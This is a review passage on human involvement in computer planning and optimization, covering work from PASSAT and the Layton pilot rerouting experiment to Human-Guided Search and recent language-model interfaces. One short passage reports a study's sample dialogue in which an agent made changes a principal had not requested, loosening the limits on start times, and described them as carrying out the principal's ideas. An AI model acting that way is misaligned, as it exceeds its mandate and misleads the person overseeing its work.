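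Drabble and Tate report that O-Plan needed considerably fewer problem-solving cycles with the operator's help than when it worked automatically. This measures the machine's effort, not the quality of the plan. Any sequence of choices that leads to a valid plan will shorten the search, and because the demonstration was scripted, its writers could make sure that the operator's choices did so. The demonstration supports the older reason for involving people, to help slow planners search. It was not a user study, and nobody measured how much of the plan originated with the operator.

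ForMAT was based on the observation that people rely heavily on past experience when they plan. It stored plans that military staff had built and let them search and browse these for something to reuse. Veloso and Mulvehill, with Michael Cox, connected it to Prodigy/Analogy, an automated planner that could adapt old plans as well as generate new ones. The two systems were linked through the rationale for each part of a plan. Staff specified their objectives and connected them to the plan, so the planner could use these reasons when it suggested changes. For example, an old deployment might include a security unit because the airport was unsafe. If the new mission uses a safe airport, the planner can suggest leaving the unit out only if that reason is recorded.

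ForMAT complicates the idea of origination because an officer can originate an alternative by retrieving a five-year-old plan, without having written any of it. The influence is still human, but it comes from whoever built the earlier plan. Veloso and Mulvehill aimed to make the two programs work together, not to measure how often staff accepted the planner's adaptations or started from scratch.

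PASSAT went furthest in having the operator write the plan. Myers, Tyson and colleagues (2002) introduced the system, short for "Plan-Authoring System based on Sketches, Advice, and Templates", in *PASSAT*. SRI developed it mainly for special operations missions. Myers, Jarvis and colleagues explain in *Mixed-initiative Planning in PASSAT* that the operator can start from a template for a standard procedure, write the steps by hand, or sketch an outline with some tasks only partly specified. PASSAT works out how to expand a sketch into a full plan or, if it can't, identifies the problems and suggests repairs. The operator can also give general advice, such as using no more than three landing zones, and PASSAT flags any step that would violate it.

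Operators can also overrule PASSAT by dropping tasks, adding their own, or telling it to ignore a constraint because they have newer information or want to explore a what-if case. Myers and colleagues allow this because they see templates as guidelines and believe no library of them will cover every situation.

That view is in some tension with the sketching tool. In PASSAT, a sketch is invalid if no legal completion of it exists under the available templates. This test will catch real mistakes, but it could also reject a good plan of a kind that nobody has written a template for. An operator with an unusual idea would then receive a list of problems and suggested repairs, some of which might make the idea more conventional. Operators can override the tool in such cases, but they have to be confident enough to do so. Myers and colleagues report no trial with users, so their account cannot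 show how often operators would keep the original idea and how often they would accept a repair that removed it.

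## An experiment with airline pilots on when the computer should suggest a route

Tools like PASSAT's sketching function are based on the idea that people should draft at least part of a plan themselves. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested whether drafting changes what professionals decide. They asked thirty airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to reroute flights around storms. Some pilots had to draw every route themselves, while others could get a route from the computer.

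All the pilots had a map with the current weather and a one-hour forecast, and could compare up to four routes. They used one of three designs:

- In the sketching design, the pilot drew a route by clicking on one navigation point after another. The computer filled in the altitudes, fuel and arrival times.
- The on-request design added a route finder. The pilot set limits for turbulence and precipitation, and the computer found the shortest route within them.
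- The automatic design had both tools and also displayed a suggested route at the start of each case, using limits of no turbulence and no precipitation.

Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten pilots to each design. After about an hour and a half of training, every pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order while thinking aloud.

### How drawing a route changed what pilots noticed

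The first flight, from Portland to Northbrook, Illinois, had a line of thunderstorms in its way. The storms reached 37,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. All thirty pilots went north around them, but the design affected how much room they left. Nine of the ten pilots in each of the on-request and automatic groups took the computer's route, which turned south fairly close to the storms. Only two of the ten sketchers chose that route, and six stayed farther north.

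The sketchers also explored more. Four of them explored both northern and southern routes in detail, compared with none of the other twenty pilots. Layton and colleagues counted a direction as explored in detail only if the pilot had a route for it on the screen.

Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance on the computer" too shallow a label for this to guide a designer. They point instead to the sketchers' having to work one leg at a time. A sketcher would reach a navigation point from which the flight could either continue north of the storm or begin turning towards its destination. To pick the next point, the pilot had to zoom in, and the enlarged map showed how close the turn came to the forecast storm. This prompted the sketchers to consider that the forecast might be wrong, and they left more room between the route and the storm. Eighteen of the twenty pilots in the other groups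 looked at the computer's finished route on the national map, often without displaying the navigation points, and decided it looked fine.

This explanation is useful because it identifies something a designer could change. The pilots' remarks support it, since the sketchers who chose routes farther north talked about the storm moving or growing. But Layton and colleagues developed the explanation after the experiment. They had predicted in general that suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but had not expected this to matter in the first case, where they admit they had overlooked the uncertainty themselves. They also did not test the mechanism separately, for example by making pilots zoom in on a route the computer had drawn.

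Layton and colleagues judged both the computer's route and the wider routes reasonable, so the pilots who accepted the computer's route had not made a mistake. Two of the pilots who sketched routes did slightly worse, because they left the original route too late and used more fuel. The first case is therefore evidence that a ready-made route changes what pilots consider, but not that it causes them to make mistakes.

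### A cost of drafting and a poor suggestion

The second case, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, was harder for the sketchers. The winds favoured a northern detour, but a southern one was tempting because the storm looked smaller on that side. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which took about eight minutes longer and burned about 3% more fuel. Nineteen of the other twenty pilots went north.

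Three sketchers and seven of the ten pilots in the on-request group had never opened the wind map. Nine of the ten on-request pilots still went north because the computer's route already went that way, so they didn't need to know about the wind to do well.

For the third case, Layton and colleagues deliberately chose weather for which the computer would suggest a poor route. The flight was from Cheyenne to San Antonio, with thunderstorms scattered over a large area. If a cautious pilot allowed no turbulence or precipitation, the computer suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that might grow and merge. It counted the gap as safe because it treated the forecast as certain. If the pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, the computer found a safer route to the west.

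One pilot in the sketching group, three in the on-request group and four in the automatic group chose the eastern route. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group explored more than one class of route in detail, so at least three of the four who made this poor choice had another kind of route to compare it with.

Several pilots in this group made the same mistake. They produced a western route, saw that it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then returned to the computer's eastern route, in effect treating it as the default, without considering what would happen if the storms on either side of it moved. One of these pilots said in the debriefing that the western route would have been preferable. This group explored the most alternatives of the three, so judging thoroughness by that number would have been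 misleading.

The sketcher who went east did so without any suggestion from the computer. This pilot decided where to go next at each navigation point, first heading east to avoid a nearby storm. Later choices took the route between the two severe storms, and the pilot never compared east and west as whole routes. Drawing leg by leg had made pilots more careful in the first case, but here it produced the same poor plan as the computer.

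Avoiding that plan did not guarantee a good one. One sketcher went east around the entire storm system, using 24% more fuel than the western route required. Two sketchers each made six attempts before settling on a route.

### What groups of ten can establish

In the last case, a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans met an isolated storm near Dallas. The computer's northern route was slightly shorter, but the storm was drifting toward it, and pilots normally prefer to pass upwind of a storm. The southern route used about 2% more fuel and took three minutes longer. Ten of the thirty pilots thought the extra safety was worth it, and Layton and colleagues say there is no objective way to decide who was right. The system's design made little difference to which route the pilots chose.

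| Pilots out of ten | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 1: explored more than one class of route | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2: did not take the efficient northern route | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 2: explored more than one class | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 3: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 3: explored more than one class | 5 | 3 | 9 |
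| Case 4: chose the computer's northern route | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Case 4: explored more than one class | 6 | 5 | 9 |

Although each group had only ten pilots, Layton and colleagues report that chance alone would produce a difference like the one in Case 1 less than 0.4% of the time. The evidence for a difference in Case 2 is weaker but still meets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

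The paper reports no significance test for the choices in Case 3, the most quoted part of the experiment. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.30 for one pilot in ten against four in ten. If the two designs had the same effect, a gap at least that large would still appear in roughly three out of ten such experiments. The result of four in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 12% and 74%.

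*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, an earlier report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the same thirty pilots, states that one design caused "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor route. The arithmetic is right, but the ratio would have halved if one more sketcher had chosen that route. The 1994 paper concludes that a design could induce 40% of pilots to choose a poor plan. However, one sketcher in ten chose it without any suggestion, so the suggestion can account for at most about three of the four pilots who chose it under that design.

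The order of the cases also complicates the results. The automatic group saw the poor suggestion after two sound ones, which may have made them more willing to accept it. This order is realistic, since an airline is unlikely to buy a system that is usually wrong, but it means that Case 3 measures the effect of a poor suggestion on pilots who had just been given some reason to trust the system.

The group that received suggestions automatically explored no more than the other two groups in the first two cases, but more than either in the last two. These figures do not show that unrequested suggestions simply make people stop looking. Perhaps the pilots searched further when the weather made the suggestion look doubtful.

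### Brittleness and the dispatchers

Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, also ran the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) covers both the pilots and the dispatchers.

Brittleness is a planner's tendency to give poor plans in situations its designers did not foresee. Any route planner, whether for airliners or drones, can be brittle, because nobody can foresee every situation. The usual safeguard, which Smith and colleagues call a "safety valve", is to have a person make the final decision. They conclude that how well this works depends on the computer's role. If the computer suggests a route early, while people are still working out the problem for themselves, the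 suggestion can change how they assess the situation and evaluate the alternatives. But to catch a brittle planner's mistake, a person needs an independent view of the situation.

The conclusion is plausible, but the three designs did not test timing cleanly. If an unrequested suggestion at the start were much more harmful than a requested one, the automatic group should have differed clearly from the on-request group. The two groups made the same choices in Case 1 and differed by only one pilot in Case 3. Some pilots in the on-request group asked for a route after a glance at the weather, so that group's suggestions often came early too. The experiment is better evidence about how drawing a route compares with reviewing one. A direct test of timing would have every pilot sketch a route and then vary when the computer's route appeared.

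### The design advice and the argument against more drafting

Layton and colleagues considered the principle of limiting automation to keep people involved "too simplistic", because people also make bad plans, and they did not recommend that pilots draw every route by hand. The southern detours in Case 2 and the 24% fuel penalty in Case 3 are examples of bad human planning. A designer has to weigh operators' mistakes against those built into the planner, which are hard to estimate because a designer who knew about them could have fixed them.

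The researchers mainly proposed that the computer find the best route in each class, such as one north and one south of a storm, and let the pilot compare them. They speculated that having to choose would make pilots look at the weather data again. They also suggested a display that dims every stretch of airway with more turbulence than the pilot will accept, which would make it easier to draw a good route by hand. When a route passed too close to a developing storm, the computer could warn the pilot or withhold its own suggestion. A simpler suggestion was to show clearly whether the map displays current or forecast weather, since some pilots had planned the first minutes of a flight using the forecast.

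Layton and colleagues acknowledged that people offered several routes may fixate on those and miss a better one. The operator would also be choosing among proposals instead of originating them. They therefore wanted pilots to keep the tools for creating their own alternatives. The disagreements in Case 4 are the best argument for this, since no single ranking would have suited all thirty pilots.

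### NASA's diversion tools and adjustable priorities

NASA later worked on diversions, in which a flight has to land somewhere other than its destination. *Developing a General Framework for Human Autonomy Teaming* (Lachter, Brandt and Shively, 2017) describes two planners for this. The Emergency Landing Planner was a cockpit aid for serious emergencies such as fires and structural damage. It searched for paths to every runway within 150 miles, estimated the risk of each, and displayed a ranked list with the main risks in under ten seconds.

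Its risk model multiplied probabilities of success. For one leg of a route, the formula was:

P(leg) = (P(stable) × P(weather)^S)^D

P(stable) is the chance of successfully flying one nautical mile in stable flight, and P(weather) is the chance of doing so in light weather. D is the distance, and S is apparently the severity of the weather. With invented values of 0.9999 for P(stable), 0.9995 for P(weather) and 2 for S, a 100-mile route through bad weather has about a 90% chance of success. A clear 150-mile detour has about a 98.5% chance, so it ranks higher. The planner then factored in the approach and the runway.

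Five teams of pilots tried this planner in 2010, each working through sixteen scenarios. In bad weather, it made their decisions much faster and somewhat better. A ranked list differs somewhat from what Layton and colleagues had proposed, because the top few entries may be very similar.

The second planner helped operators on the ground who were following many aircraft at once, much as dispatchers do. It weighed safety and time against factors such as medical facilities, maintenance and passengers' connections. At first it displayed only a ranked list of airports. NASA's researchers then added the reasons for each recommendation and sliders that let operators change the weight of each factor. They also replaced the numerical ratings with words, because pilots had found the numbers misleading.

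Moving a slider sets a goal for the planner by changing its objective function. The planner still produces the candidates, although this one could also evaluate changes the operator proposed. In a simulation with thirty aircraft to monitor, participants strongly preferred having the new features, and their average workload rating fell from 2.3 to 1.7 (p = 0.07). One participant liked seeing how the computer's decision differed from their own. Lachter and colleagues do not report how often people moved the sliders or whether they chose better airports as a result, and they list a limited ability to suggest alternatives as an issue they had not yet addressed.

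### A later test of recommendations in the cockpit

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, came closer to testing timing. In a flight simulator, 32 professional pilots used one of four versions of a diversion aid, with eight pilots per version. The baseline listed nearby airports and their conditions. The second version also recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. The third highlighted possible problems at surrounding airports throughout the flight, so that pilots could plan ahead, but never recommended an airport. The fourth showed the highlights during normal flight and recommended airports in an emergency.

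In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing and the aid recommended Hanover, the usual substitute. Other flights bound for Hamburg were also diverting to Hanover, which was running out of room, but the aid had no information about traffic.

| Version of the aid | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations only | 6 of 8 |
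| Highlights only | 4 of 8 |
| Highlights, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations alone and the baseline was statistically significant (p = 0.02 in a one-sided test). This result strengthens the case that Layton and colleagues' Case 3 reflected a real effect, although the pilots and the task were different. The lower figure for the combined version fits the idea that a recommendation does less harm to people who have already begun their own assessment, but a difference of three pilots is weak evidence for it.

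The highlights also influenced the pilots. The aid marked slightly wet runways in red, including those at Berlin, a good alternative to Hanover. Many pilots found the red hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe.

Another scenario shows that acceptance rates can overstate a recommendation's influence. A passenger had a suspected heart attack over the Atlantic, and the versions with recommendations put Casablanca first. Every pilot who saw that recommendation followed it, but seven of the eight baseline pilots, who saw no recommendation, also chose Casablanca. The reason appears to be that it was about ten minutes closer than the main alternative.

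Pilots who received recommendations could also edit the criteria behind them. Some did this because they disagreed with the preset values, and others because their preferred airport was missing from the list. Several relaxed or removed criteria until the aid recommended the airport they wanted, then took the result as confirmation, though it was weak evidence because they had changed the criteria to get it. One pilot could not get the aid to recommend their preferred airport and gave the decision more thought, which was arguably a better use of the feature. Editing the criteria could not have revealed the problem at Hanover, because the aid had no criterion for traffic.

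## Experiments in which people steer an optimization algorithm

Pilots who edited the criteria behind a recommendation could change which airport the computer recommended, but they could not control how it searched. Interactive optimization gives operators that control. The operator watches a program work on a hard problem, such as which truck should visit which customers, and directs its search. The program scores every solution with one objective function, so researchers can compare guided and unguided searches directly, which is much harder with evacuation plans. The comparison is also demanding for the operator, because knowledge that the function leaves out does not count toward the score.

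The idea of having people steer an optimization algorithm is older than mixed-initiative planning. Krolak, Felts and Marble (1971) applied it to the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of points. Exact methods could then handle only special cases or moderate numbers of points. Their program organised the data so that a person could easily find a good tour through 100 to 200 points. This approach used little computing time and left much of the solving to the person. A 1972 follow-up, *A Man-Machine Approach Toward Solving the Generalized Truck-Dispatching Problem*, reported more accurate results than earlier rules of thumb. Louis and Tang later had the operator divide a large tour problem into pieces, used a genetic algorithm to work on each piece by making new solutions from good earlier ones, and had the operator join the solved pieces.

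Other systems gave people less direct control. In interactive evolution, the operator only selects which of its solutions the computer should use to breed new ones. Some circuit-design tools let the operator adjust how the computer evaluates candidates, much as operators in later simulator studies adjusted a drone scheduler's objective function.

### How Human-Guided Search works

Much of the experimental evidence comes from Human-Guided Search (HuGS), a project at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories. *Human-guided search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2009) describes eight applications, including planning truck routes and choosing the order in which a car factory paints its cars.

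Most of these experiments use local search, which starts from a complete solution and tries small changes, called moves, such as swapping two neighbouring deliveries. A simple version keeps only the moves that improve the score. It eventually reaches a local optimum, a solution that no single move can improve, although a much better one may be several moves away. Tabu search escapes by taking the best available move even when that makes the solution worse. It then blocks moves that would undo recent ones for a while, so that the search doesn't immediately return to the same local optimum.

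In HuGS, the operator sees one current solution and can edit it by hand, start a search from it, stop the search at any time, or return to an earlier solution. The operator also marks each element of the problem, such as a customer, as having high, medium or low mobility. Every move the computer makes must operate on a high-mobility element and leave all low-mobility elements alone. Medium-mobility elements can therefore shift only when a high-mobility element displaces them.

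Suppose seven deliveries are in the order 1 to 7, and the only allowed move is to swap two neighbours. The operator gives delivery 3 low mobility, deliveries 5 and 6 medium mobility, and the rest high mobility. Delivery 3 stays where it is, and nothing can cross it. Deliveries 1 and 2, on its left, can be in either order. The four deliveries on its right would have 4! = 24 possible orders, but 5 and 6 can never swap with each other, so only the 12 orders with 5 before 6 remain. The search can therefore reach 2 × 12 = 24 of the 7! = 5,040 orderings.

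Klau and colleagues give 12 orderings for their version of this example, apparently because they forgot the two possible orders on the left. Their rules allow at least 18, wherever the fixed element is. The error doesn't affect their point that three marks can remove more than 99% of the possibilities.

*Human-Guided Tabu Search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2002) introduced a guidable tabu search that uses the same marks to control its own moves. After each move, it sets the elements it just changed to medium mobility for a number of rounds so that it can't simply reverse the move. If it keeps changing the same few elements, it briefly restricts those too. The user sets the required amount of variety with a number between 0 and 1. An earlier version used a weight in a formula instead, which users had trouble understanding.

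### Ten minutes of guidance against hours of search

The first test used truck routing, with limits on what each truck could carry and when each customer would accept a delivery. The best known solutions to the standard problems it used needed 11.5 vehicles on average. The computer spent 90 minutes preparing promising solutions, and people then guided it for another 90. The guided solutions averaged 11.88 vehicles, compared with 12.06 when the same program ran alone for 20 hours, a saving of about one vehicle in every five or six problems. The program used a simple exhaustive search that was not competitive by itself, but with guidance it matched the best average that any single algorithm had achieved up to 1999.

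The 2002 experiment tested whether guidance would also help a stronger algorithm, tabu search. One task was a delivery problem, in which a truck with a limited range has to drop off as many packages as possible. The other was a graph-layout problem, in which the points of a network diagram have to be rearranged so that as few lines as possible cross. Seven students took part, four on each problem, after two to four hours of training. Each student did five ten-minute trials guiding tabu search and five guiding an exhaustive search on each problem they were assigned. The table compares the 20 guided tabu results for each problem with those of unguided tabu search.

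| Minutes of unguided search | Delivery: guided result better / worse | Graph layout: guided result better / worse / tied |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 / 4 | 14 / 3 / 3 |
| 20 | 10 / 10 | 11 / 6 / 3 |
| 60 | 8 / 12 | 10 / 8 / 2 |
| 150 | 4 / 16 | 9 / 9 / 2 |

Klau and colleagues report that ten guided minutes were comparable to about 70 unguided ones, since unguided search needed 61 minutes on average to match the guided results on the delivery problem and 79 to match them on the layout problem. A few trials in which unguided search took very long or never caught up raise those averages. On the delivery problem, unguided search was already ahead of the guided results in half the trials after 20 minutes.

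After 150 minutes, guided and unguided search had nine wins each on graph layout, but the guided layouts won by an average of 2.33 crossings and lost by an average of 6.89. If wins and losses are weighted by their average size, unguided search had roughly caught up on both problems by 20 minutes. Ten minutes of guidance was therefore equivalent to 20 minutes of computing when comparing average scores, or 70 minutes when comparing the average time unguided search took to catch up.

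Only four students worked on each problem, and they came from selective universities. Klau and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to show that some people can guide a search, not that most can. Some of the students did consistently better than others.

In a second experiment, experienced users, including some of the researchers, had half an hour to improve solutions that the computer had already worked on for five hours. On delivery and on job-shop scheduling, which assigns the steps of factory jobs to machines, their improvements were slightly larger than those from ten more hours of unguided search. On graph layout, the unguided search did better, averaging 250.75 crossings against the users' 251.13, because it found a much better solution in one case.

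### What the operators added to the solutions

The researchers also observed that when the search got stuck, users often made several manual moves that temporarily worsened the score, then restarted the algorithm. Sometimes they lowered the mobility of the elements they had moved, to stop the search from returning to the old solution. A single attempt usually failed, but repeated attempts often produced a new best solution.

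On the delivery problem, a good strategy was to remove a whole cluster of customers far from the rest of the route and forbid the computer to put them back. The person saw that all of them had to be removed together. The computer was unlikely to try this because it evaluated one small change at a time, and dropping one or two of the customers barely shortened the trip.

This counts as originating steps under the definitions used for planning, and the marks count as constraints. It rarely produces a new alternative, partly because the sessions with precomputed solutions began from one the machine had already built. People also contribute by starting and stopping the search, which the HACT taxonomy would credit to the operator as moderator. That contribution leaves no trace in the solution. None of the HuGS experiments reports how much of the final solutions people had placed by hand.

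Users had more room for invention in packing problems. The task was to fit rectangles into a strip of fixed width and keep the result as short as possible. The computer tried many orders of the rectangles, placing each one as low and then as far left as it would go. In two hours, it came within 3.3% to 4.3% of the optimum on three sets of standard problems. Users then had to get one percentage point closer, and they did so on all fifteen problems, taking about fifteen minutes on average and never more than thirty.

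The users froze the parts that already fitted well, had the computer work on the rest, and devised multi-step repairs to close gaps. Klau and colleagues report that the bottom-left rule often could not have produced the resulting packings from any order of the rectangles. This is the project's strongest evidence that people originated solutions, because the rule would not have reached those packings however long it ran.

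The users' speed is less impressive because they knew the score they had to reach. They could use it to decide whether to keep going and when to stop, while the unguided program had no such help. Each problem also had only one trial. On another standard problem, users had no set target, so the result is easier to interpret. They reached a height of 46 in about fifteen minutes, when the best published height appeared to be 47.

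People had much more difficulty with a simplified version of protein folding, in which a chain of amino acids has to fold on a grid so that certain ones end up side by side. Klau and colleagues suspect that the geometry was too unintuitive. While trying to make manual editing less tedious, they developed a new kind of move, in which shifting one amino acid pulls its neighbours along. With these moves, the tabu search on its own found new best solutions to the three longest standard problems they tried. For one of these problems, earlier researchers had conjectured that the lowest possible energy was −52, but the program found a solution with an energy of −53.

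They call this having the "researcher in the loop". It means a human contribution can disappear from the operator's record because someone has built it into the software.

### Which parts of the job people did well

A whole session mixes many skills, so Scott, Lesh and Klau tested three of them separately in *Investigating Human-Computer Optimization* (2001). Three experienced users worked on truck-routing schedules with 100 customers each.

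In the first task, the three users set the mobilities to focus the search, then let it run for up to two minutes. Their focused searches improved 63% of the schedules, compared with 50% for unfocused searches. All three users were ahead of the unfocused search for the first 30 to 40 seconds, but only one was still ahead after two minutes. This may be because a narrow search reaches promising moves sooner but later misses improvements outside the area the user chose.

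The second task was to point out customers whose reassignment could improve the schedule. Picking at random would have been right 10.9% of the time, and the three users were right 15.8%, 19.1% and 9.2% of the time. They hated the task, and one complained that finding the best customer to move is "what the computer is good at".

The users did better at deciding when to stop the search. They watched a progress report and tried to stop once they had most of the benefit. On average, they stopped after 57 to 59 seconds and obtained 74% to 81% of the benefit of running the full two minutes. Always stopping at 60 seconds would have obtained 68%, and a fixed limit would have needed to be about 90 seconds to match the better users.

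Scott and colleagues concluded that people are especially good at managing computing effort and at focusing short searches, and less good at spotting promising areas by eye. This ranking is tentative because the study had only three participants. The researchers also caution that a computer might one day automate the users' strategies. They did not compare the users with a program that sets mobilities or stops searches by more sophisticated rules.

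People also responded quite differently to the same schedule. On one schedule the three users gave 86% of the customers the same mobility, and on another they agreed on none. Two novices later did about 40 focusing trials each. On 58% of the schedules, the improvements they achieved differed by at least half of the best known improvement. Two operators working separately might therefore explore more than one operator working for twice as long.

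### When people only supply ratings

In another family of systems, the algorithm chooses what to try next and the person judges it. Bayesian optimization, a common method of this kind, estimates statistically how good each untested option is and uses those estimates to pick the next one. *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2022) tested this method with 40 novice designers. Designers guided by the optimizer produced better designs but felt less in control.

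People asked to evaluate points for an optimization algorithm may try to steer it instead. In *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization* (2020), participants supplied the values from which a Bayesian optimizer learned. Most of their responses were far from the true values, but they scored significantly higher than the optimizer alone. Many of them were probably pushing the algorithm towards areas they considered promising, so an analyst who treated their responses as honest measurements would wrongly conclude that they were poor judges of the values.

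This also makes it harder to learn people's preferences from their ratings. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* that measuring preferences is first a problem of interface design, and only then one of modelling. Rating scales and forced choices can both produce inconsistent answers over a long series of questions.

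### What faster algorithms leave for people to do

Klau and colleagues left open whether guidance matters more or less as algorithms get faster, but their data contain a hint that it saves less time when the algorithm is better. On the delivery problem, ten minutes of guided exhaustive search matched more than 150 minutes of that search alone, while ten minutes of guided tabu search matched 61 minutes of unguided tabu search. On graph layout, the figures were 135 and 79 minutes. Guided tabu search still produced better results than guided exhaustive search.

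For some of the older problems, programs now find such good solutions that a person steering them can hardly improve the result. *Cascaded Large-Scale TSP Solving with Unified Neural Guidance* (2025) compares five programs on a travelling salesman problem with 13,509 cities. Given two hours, each came within 0.002% of the shortest tour on average. *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search* (2026) found that tours people draw without help are also close to optimal and share much of the structure of optimal tours. People can contribute more when a problem is still hard for computers, or when the formula being optimized is wrong or incomplete.

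Recent work has therefore moved towards helping people change the formula. *LAPPI* (2025) describes the usual cycle, in which the system shows a solution, the user reacts, and the system revises the weights or constraints and solves the problem again. A language model can now translate the user's reaction into these revisions, which spares the user the mathematics but adds another source of error.

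*Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) includes a sample dialogue about school start times. A speaker in the role of a principal asks whether students could be spread more evenly over the day, or whether one school could start at 9:30 "just for comparison's sake". The agent makes both changes in a single run, so the principal can't tell what either would do alone. It also allows much larger departures from the current start times, which the principal had not requested, and reports this as part of carrying out the principal's ideas.

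*ParetoChat* (2026) found a similar problem with a chat interface for balancing conflicting goals. The interface reduced the number of solutions that a simulated decision-maker had to review. But when a user repeatedly asked for the smallest possible delivery delay, the system translated this into a weighted sum, in which other goals could still outweigh delay. It did what the user meant only after being asked for "lexicographic optimization", the technical term for satisfying one goal completely before considering the next. A user who didn't know the term might have accepted the compromise.

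People can also steer the development of the algorithm itself. In *SailSearch*, Verma, Sarpatwar and colleagues (2026) describe one researcher working with two language-model agents. One agent wrote and tested programs, the other read the literature and proposed directions, and the researcher passed messages between them. One of their two projects was Market Split, a puzzle in which a set of yes-or-no choices must satisfy several equations at once. The resulting algorithm found the first reported solutions without a graphics processor to 18 of 33 previously open problems.

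The second agent came up with several of the main technical ideas, including searching many equivalent mathematical descriptions of the same problem. Most of the researcher's corrections concerned objectives, standards of evidence and computing time. When the first agent proposed abandoning a whole approach after a few small failures, the researcher objected and asked the second agent for new directions. The researcher also asked whether a slow preparatory step was worth the time, and the first agent then measured this and designed a schedule that starts with quick searches.

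This is similar to what Scott and colleagues' users did best with their two-minute searches, although the stakes were much higher and the timescale much longer. Verma and colleagues did not run the projects without the researcher, so they cannot say whether the agents would have reached the same algorithm alone.

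## Experiments in which people supply goals, strategies or a first draft

People who guide a search mostly react to solutions the computer has already built. Designers can also ask them for a goal the plan must meet, a strategy for the planner to follow, or a draft for it to check and complete. The choice affects what a person can originate. Someone who supplies a goal can change the plan's whole purpose without adding a step, while someone who supplies a draft proposes the steps themselves.

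### Steering goals instead of actions

A planner can search forwards, trying actions that are possible in the current situation, or backwards, looking for actions that would achieve the goal. An interface can involve the operator in this search, for example by having them pick the next action. Michael Cox, who had helped connect ForMAT to an automated planner, thought a different way of presenting planning might suit people better. In *Mixed-Initiative Goal Manipulation*, Cox and Zhang (2007) proposed an interface in which operators set and "steer" goals on a visual display and assign resources to them. The planner may still search, but the operator doesn't need to understand the search process.

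Suppose an aid worker has four trucks and wants to deliver food to five villages today. With a search interface, the worker might decide which truck to load first. With a goal interface, the worker could postpone one delivery until tomorrow or send less food, and the planner would work out the loading. Cox and Zhang describe such changes as moving goals until they balance available resources against the constraints of a changing environment.

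Cox and Zhang compared the two presentations and found that many users performed better with goals. This supports hiding the search from operators, but better performance doesn't mean people contributed more of the plan. The aid worker makes an important decision about who eats today, but the planner could still choose every action. A goal display might also encourage people to scale back a goal when they could have found another way to achieve it, such as borrowing a boat. Cox and Zhang's design left some room for such ideas because users could change the structure of earlier plans.

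### Giving the planner a strategy

A strategy describes how to reach a goal without listing the steps. In *Collaborative Planning with Encoding of Users’ High-level Strategies*, Kim, Banks and Shah tested whether a planner could use strategies from people new to a problem. Their 36 participants, mostly students, each solved two problems from an international planning competition, one about flying passengers between cities and one about pointing satellites at targets in space. Participants saw maps and tables, and had 30 minutes per problem to write a strategy and a full plan.

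One participant wrote, "I tried to have every passenger meet in city2". The researchers translated this into a preference that, at some point in the plan, all the passengers should be in city 2. A preference differs from a hard constraint in that the planner may break it but pays a penalty:

score = cost of the actions + penalties for broken preferences

The penalty for breaking a preference was 20% of the estimated cost of solving the problem. If that estimate was 50, the penalty was 10. A plan that cost 48 but did not bring everyone together would score 58 and lose to a plan that cost 55 and did. Because the planner could still break a preference, a bad strategy could not make the problem unsolvable, as a hard constraint might.

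The researchers could encode 53 of the 72 strategies. Others, such as advice to "pass by any bottlenecks", were too vague. The researchers then ran the planner for 30 minutes with and without each strategy and compared the plans by their original cost, leaving out the penalties. The table gives the average costs, where lower is better, and the share of participants' own actions that also appeared in the machine's plans.

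| Problem | Planner alone | Planner with strategies | People alone | Participants' actions in the machine's plan, without → with strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, basic | 53 | 52.1 | 44.7 | 24% → 28% |
| Flights, with quantities such as fuel | 18,210 | 15,840 | 7,869 | 12% → 24% |
| Flights, with durations | 806 | 707 | 656 | 18% → 21% |
| Satellites, basic | 43 | 44.1 | 47.5 | 58% → 59% |
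| Satellites, with quantities | 199.8 | 168 | 157.8 | 36% → 44% |
| Satellites, with durations | 51 | 46 | 40.3 | 23% → 31% |

Kim and colleagues report an average improvement of 12.6%, which matches the average for the four harder problems, where each improvement was statistically significant. The average over all six problems is about 8%. In the basic satellite problem, the planner had already found the best possible plan, so the strategies could only lead to an equally good plan or a worse one.

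More surprisingly, the plans participants made on their own had lower average costs than those the planner made with their strategies in five of the six problems. On the flight problem with fuel, people's plans cost less than half as much as those the planner made without strategies, and adding the strategies closed only about 23% of that gap. The written strategies didn't capture everything that went into people's plans. Someone who wrote that one plane should do most of the flying, for example, presumably also knew when to make an exception.

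People were less reliable at following the rules. Six of their 72 plans were invalid, probably because of arithmetic errors or goals they had missed. The researchers had also chosen problems that a person could solve in half an hour. On a problem with hundreds of flights, people might still be able to write a strategy even if they couldn't write the whole plan.

Most of a person's actions usually did not appear in the machine's plan, even when the planner had that person's strategy. Supplying the strategy raised the overlap between the two plans by 1 to 12 percentage points. However, the overlap measure counts an action as different if any detail differs, such as which of two planes carries a passenger. A plan could follow a participant's idea of meeting in city 2 exactly and still match few of that participant's actions.

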